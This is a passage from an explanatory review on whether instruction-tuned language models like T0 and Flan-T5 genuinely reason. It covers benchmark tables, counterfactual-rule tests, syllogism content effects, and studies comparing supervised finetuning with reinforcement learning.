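| Tracking 7 shuffled objects | 14 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Web of lies (who tells the truth) | 50 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 50 | 56.8 | 51.6 | 65.6 |
| Temporal sequences | 25 | 28.8 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Ordering 3 objects | 33 | 74.4 | 66.4 | 55.4 |

Tracking shuffled objects is a good test of written reasoning because the model has to update who holds what after every swap. Flan-T5 scored at or below chance, and CoT-T5 did somewhat better, which suggests that it learned a little about keeping track from the explanations. But CoT-T5 scored 11 points lower than Flan-T5 on ordering three objects, which Flan-T5 had done well. A general improvement in step-by-step inference should not have made ordering worse. Even GPT-4 scored only 42.4 on tracking three objects when it answered directly, so failing that task without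 written steps does not by itself show that a model cannot reason.

In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) instead trained Flan-T5 on explanations from only one subject. They used a large OpenAI model to generate 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 training questions from GSM8K and kept the solutions with correct answers. They then tested the models on other arithmetic problems and on BBH.

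| Flan-T5 | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | BBH, direct | BBH, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 13.5 | 24.0 | 17.7 | 39.9 | 35.8 |
| 3B, after | 22.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| 11B, before | 16.1 | 51.7 | 39.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| 11B, after | 27.1 | 63.0 | 35.6 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

The gain on MultiArith shows some transfer, because the model had not trained on that dataset. Fu and colleagues describe this as transfer to new words. The training problems might add apples and bananas, and the test problems dogs and cats, but the operation is the same. The transfer wasn't fully reliable, since the larger model got worse on SVAMP.

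They explain the collapse on BBH by saying that a small model loses general abilities in exchange for a special one, but that can't be the whole explanation. Many BBH questions offer only a few options, so even a model with no reasoning ability would score well above zero by guessing. A score of 0.0 more likely means that the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form. Still, better arithmetic reasoning did not visibly improve other kinds of reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a single general skill.

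### Familiar problems with altered rules

A model can solve a familiar type of problem with a method that works only for the usual version. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested for this by changing the rules. They write a task as a function

*y* = *f*_w(*x*)

where *x* is the input, *y* the correct output and *w* the set of background rules. They then keep *x* and change *w*. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic and 82 in base 9, where a carry happens at nine instead of ten. A model with a general method for addition should do about equally well in both, while a model that relies on familiar sums should do worse in base 9.

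The 11 tasks included programming in a version of Python that counts list positions from one, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and drawing conclusions from false premises. Wu and colleagues added simpler questions, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9, to check that the models had understood each new rule.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially below their scores on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on habits specific to the usual rules. The drop alone doesn't prove recitation, because a person who adds fluently in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues did not test T0 or Flan-T5, but these much weaker models from 2021 and 2022 are unlikely to be more flexible.

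*MatheMagic* (2025) runs a similar test, changing the rules of arithmetic and giving examples of the new rules in the prompt. It counts how often a model gives the answer that would be right under the normal rules, and models struggled to suppress those answers. The score of the smallest, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, mostly reflected how often the scoring program could read its answers, although the model sometimes seemed to be reasoning.

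The believability of a conclusion is another surface detail that should not affect whether a model judges an argument valid. "All cats are animals; some animals are pets; therefore some cats are pets" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion. Replacing "pets" with "fish" keeps the same form but makes the conclusion absurd, so the mistake is much easier to notice. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested several models on such arguments, including Flan-PaLM 2, a larger relative of Flan-T5. All the models judged syllogisms more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one, and they tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

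People made the same mistake in an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, accepting invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. A model's sensitivity to content therefore shows that its reasoning is not purely abstract, but it can't show that the model does not reason, unless we also conclude that people do not reason.

The effect is also much weaker in good recent models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares 14 models on syllogisms whose logic agrees or conflicts with intuition. The accuracy gap between the two kinds was under 2 points for the best models and up to 46.9 points for weaker ones.

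### The case for reasoning

NLI requires inference, and T0 did better at it than T5+LM without training on any NLI dataset. Neither contamination of the pretraining text nor a rise in valid answers can by itself explain that gain. T0 also beat random guessing in Kung and Peng's tests when it could give only valid labels. Its high scores with misleading prompts are evidence against instruction following, but they also suggest that its comparison of two sentences was fairly robust to the surrounding wording.

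NLI items differ in how much inference they require. If a hypothesis restates part of a long premise, a model can answer correctly in one step. On ANLI's harder items, T0 was only modestly above chance. Lampinen and colleagues designed a simpler NLI task in which models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Accuracy was high, and false premises made no significant difference. The larger language models they tested could therefore draw a one-step conclusion that conflicts with common knowledge, even though believability affected the models' judgements of syllogisms.

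The evidence better supports the claim that T0 acquired, or learned to use, a transferable skill at relating short pieces of text than the claim that it acquired general reasoning. That skill involves inference, but it did not extend reliably to problems with several steps.

### Does tuning create an ability or draw it out?

Some researchers accept that instruction-tuned models solve new problems but think the ability comes from pretraining and that tuning only makes it easier to use. One way to make the distinction precise is to compare the tuned model's zero-shot score with the best score an untuned model can reach with any prompt, including one with solved examples. If the tuned model scores no higher, there is no need to suppose that tuning added an ability, but if it does score higher, tuning did something that prompting could not.

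Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared the two kinds of score directly. They tuned 90 models, starting from LLaMA-2 and Mistral and using 37 of FLAN's tasks as training data. The base models scored close to chance without solved examples, but when they were given examples, their scores across tasks correlated significantly with those of the tuned models.

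They also trained models to write their own solved examples before answering, then gave those examples to the untuned base model. This separates interpreting the instruction from performing the task. The base model's scores again correlated with the tuned model's.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do, just as it limits the base model. In their account, both models extrapolate from their pretraining data rather than only retrieving what they have memorised. But the correlation between the two models' scores is weaker evidence for such a limit than it may seem. Some tasks are easier than others for almost any model, so the scores could correlate even if tuning had added a new skill. A task that the tuned model solves but the base model fails under every prompt would be much better evidence that tuning can go beyond the limit.

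FLAN is a clear case of tuning drawing out an ability, because its base model translated French almost as well as FLAN once the prompt contained five examples. T5 looks different. The untuned model stayed near chance on MMLU even with solved examples, and tuning doubled its score at 11 billion parameters, so by the definition above, tuning added an ability. But most of the knowledge for MMLU's 57 subjects probably came from pretraining rather than the Flan data, and tuning taught the model to use it to choose among four options. The study of 56 base models by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues supports this, since accuracy still rose with pretraining computation after every model had the same practice.

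The definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody can try every prompt. A higher score after tuning might mean only that researchers had not found the right prompt for the base model. An ability that comes from pretraining is just as useful to someone who needs a model to classify contracts or check claims, but its source matters for predicting what more tuning would achieve. If pretraining sets the limit, adding thousands of tasks will bring diminishing returns, and a better pretrained model will help more.

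### Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning

T0 and Flan-T5 learned through supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers. Many later reasoning models also went through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If reinforcement learning produces broader skills, the weak transfer in T0 and Flan-T5 may come from their training method.

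*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a card game in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With two queens and two twos, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 is a correct answer under the training rule. Under the test rule, the same cards add up to 28, and a correct answer is 12 + 12 + 2 − 2.

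| Test with a changed rule | Starting score | After reinforcement learning | After supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |

In the navigation task, the training rule used compass directions and the new rule used left and right. The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 probably means the finetuned model kept giving compass directions. Chu and colleagues also found supervised finetuning useful, because it stabilised the answer format enough for reinforcement learning to work.

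These experiments trained a model on one task under one rule, whereas Flan 2022 has 1,836 tasks and many prompt formats. They show what narrow supervised finetuning can do, and the collapse in BBH scores of Fu and colleagues' arithmetic models looks similar, but they do not show that T0 or Flan-T5 merely memorised.

Memorisation and transfer can also occur together. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes models given supervised finetuning on puzzles where each person either always lies or always tells the truth. These models memorised part of their training data, but those trained on puzzles with a given number of people also improved, in most cases, on puzzles with other numbers, even when they answered without writing any steps.

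In the most recent comparison, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute the contrast, arguing that earlier studies gave supervised finetuning too little data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on them from 33.8 to 43.8.

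Supervised finetuning did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in total. But reinforcement learning had generated eight attempts per problem. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised finetuning the same number of correct attempts, about 39,000, it did almost as well. It matched reinforcement learning when they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of those attempts still contained correct steps. The best mixture then did better than reinforcement learning. The researchers think more data helped partly because a small dataset leaves out rare solution methods.

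Two details limit that conclusion. The best mixture took 90% of its solutions from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so supervised finetuning was partly copying what that model had learned. Answer format may also account for some of the gains. The base model scored 10.9 on BBH and 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose questions mostly have ten options. One of the finetuned models scored 42.1 on BBH, almost as high as the reinforcement learning model, but 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would give. It was probably failing to give answers in a readable format, since it cannot have lost its reasoning ability on only one benchmark.

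By late 2025, an open model with 8 billion parameters had scored nearly twice as high on BBH as the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, so Flan-T5's failures on these puzzles are not due to a limit shared by all language models.
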